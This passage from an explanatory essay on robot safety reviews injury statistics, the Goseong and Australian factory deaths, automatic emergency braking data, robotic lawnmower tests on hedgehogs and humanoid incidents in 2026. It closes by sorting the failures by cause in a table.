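Calculating a risk requires both the number of people hurt and the hours people spent near robots, and none of these studies includes the hours. American deaths stayed roughly level over the 26 years Layne studied, while the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests only weakly that each robot became less dangerous, because worldwide installations are a poor substitute for the hours American workers spent within reach of a robot.

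The Ohio figures have the same problem. Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. If a plant's injuries fall from ten a year to five while its workers spend half as many hours near the robots, the risk per hour has not changed.

Injury records also omit near misses. A worker who jumps clear of a robot arm has no injury to claim for, and a gate switch that fails while nobody is inside may leave no record at all. Such events are probably far more common than injuries, so counting them would reveal a faulty design sooner.

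There is also no separate count of accidents with robots designed to work without a fence. The Ohio researchers classified 76% of their claims as "collaborative", but this is not a count of collaborative robots. They inferred the category from descriptions of one to three sentences, and it covered applications such as assembly, welding and material handling. In 55% of the claims, they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. We therefore don't know whether force-limited arms injure people more or less often than fenced ones.

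Better records would not be expensive. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* points out that a standard classification for robot injuries would help investigators, who in Washington State still search for cases by keyword. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number so that researchers can distinguish types of robot.

### The death at a South Korean packing plant

On the evening of November 7, 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, grabbed a man in his forties and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died of head and chest injuries. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, he was checking whether the robot's sensor worked.

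The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) gave the widely repeated account that the robot had apparently failed to tell the man from the boxes of peppers it was handling. If that account is right, the accident was a failure of understanding, and a more intelligent robot might seem to be the remedy.

The police soon gave a different explanation. Kim's Associated Press report, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, quotes an unnamed police official who said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". The robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes. Security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, and this probably triggered the arm.

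If so, the sensor worked correctly, because there was a box in front of it. The robot had no means of detecting people, so it could not have confused a person with a box, and its automatic response was meant to move boxes rather than protect anyone.

The usual advice to cut the power before entering does not work for testing a sensor, which has to be on. A separate switch for the arm's motors would have let the man keep the arm still while he held a box in front of the sensor and watched an indicator light. If he also needed to see the arm respond, he could have sent a box along the conveyor and watched from outside the robot's reach.

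Some tests do require a person near a moving arm. Industrial robots normally have a manual mode for this, which limits the arm to 0.25 m/s and lets it move only while the person holds a switch in its middle position. If the person lets go or clenches their hand in fright, the robot stops. Any one of these measures would probably have saved him, and none requires the robot to recognise a person.

It is unclear whether the plant lacked such protection or the man had bypassed it. According to Kim, the police initially thought human error was a more likely cause than a machine fault. But picking up a box is a foreseeable part of testing a box sensor, so a risk assessment should have covered it.

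A death at an Australian fertiliser factory was very similar. WorkSafe's *Worker fatally injured by a robot palletiser* (2013) reports that a machine operator accidentally activated a light sensor while the robot still had power. This set off the arm, which trapped him against steel rollers. Somebody had added another, unguarded gate to the fence after the robot was installed, and people could squeeze through a gap without triggering any safety device.

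### Automatic emergency braking

Statistics are much better for cars than for factory robots, because police and insurers record crashes and researchers can compare cars that have a safety system with similar cars that don't. Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision, is the largest field test of a reactive mechanism. Many systems use a trained network to recognise pedestrians, so they aren't purely reactive, but their response is fixed.

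In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, estimated that warnings combined with automatic braking halved the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle in front and cut the rate of such crashes with injuries by 56%. A 2025 study by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, found that the technology had improved slightly, preventing 46% of crashes into the vehicle in front in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% in those from 2021 to 2023.

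The reduction in pedestrian crashes is much smaller than the reduction in rear-end crashes. Cicchino estimated in 2022 that braking systems with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27%. PARTS found a 9% reduction in a somewhat different group, frontal crashes between a single vehicle and a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle. The two estimates differ too much for either to be treated as settled.

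In Cicchino's study, the systems reduced pedestrian crashes by about a third both in daylight and at night under street lights. She found no benefit on unlit roads, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. The institute later tested three cars with a pedestrian dummy and found that reflective strips, which help human drivers notice pedestrians, made the dummy harder for two of the cars to detect.

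Robots have some advantages over cars. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop once the brakes take hold, whereas the robot arm in the earlier example needs 15 centimetres. A slow robot can also stop for a false alarm without causing a rear-end collision. But robots share cars' problems with detecting people. A household robot that relies on an ordinary camera may have as much trouble in an unlit hallway as a car does on an unlit road, and it will have no driver to brake when it misses someone.

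The road data show that a simple mechanism can prevent many injuries, but not that it is enough by itself. Halving crashes is a major success for a car because the system adds to what the driver already does. If a robot's only protection is a sensor that stops it, missing half of the dangerous encounters would be disastrous.

### Robotic lawnmowers

A robotic lawnmower is one of the few household robots with a blade, and it often runs unattended. Hedgehogs are a hard test of its safety because they are small and tend to curl up instead of running away.

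Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested 18 robotic mower models on dead hedgehogs of four weight classes, each in three positions. All 18 had to touch a hedgehog before they detected it. None detected the youngest animals, which weighed less than 200 grams. Some mowers caused extensive damage, but others consistently caused none, even though they too reacted only after contact.

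The difference lay partly in mechanical design. The safer machines tended to have pivoting blades, which fold back when they hit something solid, and skid plates, which help keep the animal's body away from the blades. Front-wheel drive was also associated with less damage. These features reduce harm without helping the mower detect a hedgehog, which is the same approach as choosing a gripper that can't crush a finger.

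A child's hand lying flat in the grass, or a light animal, may not push hard enough on a robot mower's cover to trigger its contact sensor, much as a robot arm can fail to detect a finger caught close to a joint. The German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest has reported weaknesses of this kind in tests with dummies of children's limbs. Cameras can help in daylight, but it is simpler to keep children off the lawn while the mower is running and to mow only by day, when hedgehogs are mostly asleep.

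### Humanoid incidents in 2026

A video that spread in early June 2026 shows a humanoid robot in a blue clown wig kicking a small boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree G1 and cites a Shanghai Daily report that the boy was not seriously hurt. His mother complained that staff were slow to react.

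Accounts differ on who or what controlled the robot. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (RT en Español, 2026), from a Russian state broadcaster, reports the parents' claim that staff were operating it. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that the boy leaned in close while the robot was performing a spinning kick, and that humanoids at such shows typically perform programmed moves. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) cites engineers who said the robot was functioning "as intended".

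That may well be true, but it isn't reassuring, because a robot programmed to kick at a set moment will kick whatever is there, just as the Goseong robot grabbed whatever was near the box. A rope keeping the audience three metres away, the distance Brooks recommends, would have prevented the injury whether a program or a person controlled the robot. A rope would also be safer than a sensor that stops the routine, because a robot that stops mid-kick is on one leg and could fall.

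Lim puts the force of the G1's kick at about 100 newtons, below the 110-newton limit for lasting contact with an adult's abdomen. The estimate is doubtful because, in the spring model from the contact limits, a foot with an effective mass of 2 kilograms would produce 100 newtons at only about 0.7 m/s, and a spinning kick is surely faster. Lim also reports that experts thought even 100 newtons could injure a young child's internal organs.

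In an earlier incident in March, Lim reports, a G1 swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi Province and injured a child. In another in May, according to NDTV, a robot at a school sports day in Xinjiang tripped, fell and began throwing kung-fu kicks while the performers around it backed away. NDTV says the number of people had confused the robot, but a video cannot establish this. The robot may have lost its balance and continued its routine on the ground.

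Two other incidents involved a restaurant robot in California and a humanoid in Shaoxing that kicked away an engineer's remote control. Their causes are too unclear to classify, but the second shows that a robot can knock a handheld stop button away from its operator. A robot should stop or sit down by itself when it loses contact with the remote control, and someone out of its reach should have a second remote.

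### Sorting the failures by cause

The accidents and tests fall into four groups: the safeguard was absent, someone bypassed it, the sensor failed to detect what was there, or the machine misinterpreted the situation.

| Case | Main cause | Simple measure that might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Die-casting plant, US, 1984 | Safeguard bypassed | A sensor inside the safety rail |
| Fertiliser factory, Australia | Safeguard absent | A fence without gaps and a gate that cuts the power |
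| Packing plant, Goseong, 2023 | Safeguard absent or bypassed | Switching off the arm while testing the sensor |
| Welding line, Japan, 2025 | Safeguard absent or bypassed | Locking out the robot during checks |
| Pedestrians on unlit roads | Sensor blind | Lower speed, or a sensor that works in the dark |
| Hedgehogs and lawnmowers | Sensor blind | Skid plates, pivoting blades and mowing by day |
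| Child kicked, Xinjiang, 2026 | Safeguard absent | A barrier around the performance |
| Child hit, Shanxi, 2026 | Probably safeguard absent | A barrier around the performance |
| Cruise collision, 2023 | Situation misunderstood | Staying still after hitting a possible pedestrian |

Robert Williams's death belongs in the first group if his family's account is correct, and in the second if the manufacturer's is. The Cruise collision fits two groups because the car's sensors also failed to identify the woman underneath. The table omits the sports-day robot because nobody has established why it fell.

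Most of these cases called for a fence, switch or sensor that someone had left out, bypassed or chosen badly, rather than a machine that understood people better. Layne's figures support this for factories, where the typical victim was close to a powered robot that was running as programmed.

But the table is not a random sample of cases, and the records behind it are biased towards simple failures. Industrial robots do one job in one place, so they have few opportunities to misunderstand anything. The records would also miss many harms that a household robot could cause through its tasks. If a robot mixed bleach with ammonia, the hospital would probably record a poisoning, and a keyword search for "robot" would find the case only if the record included that word.
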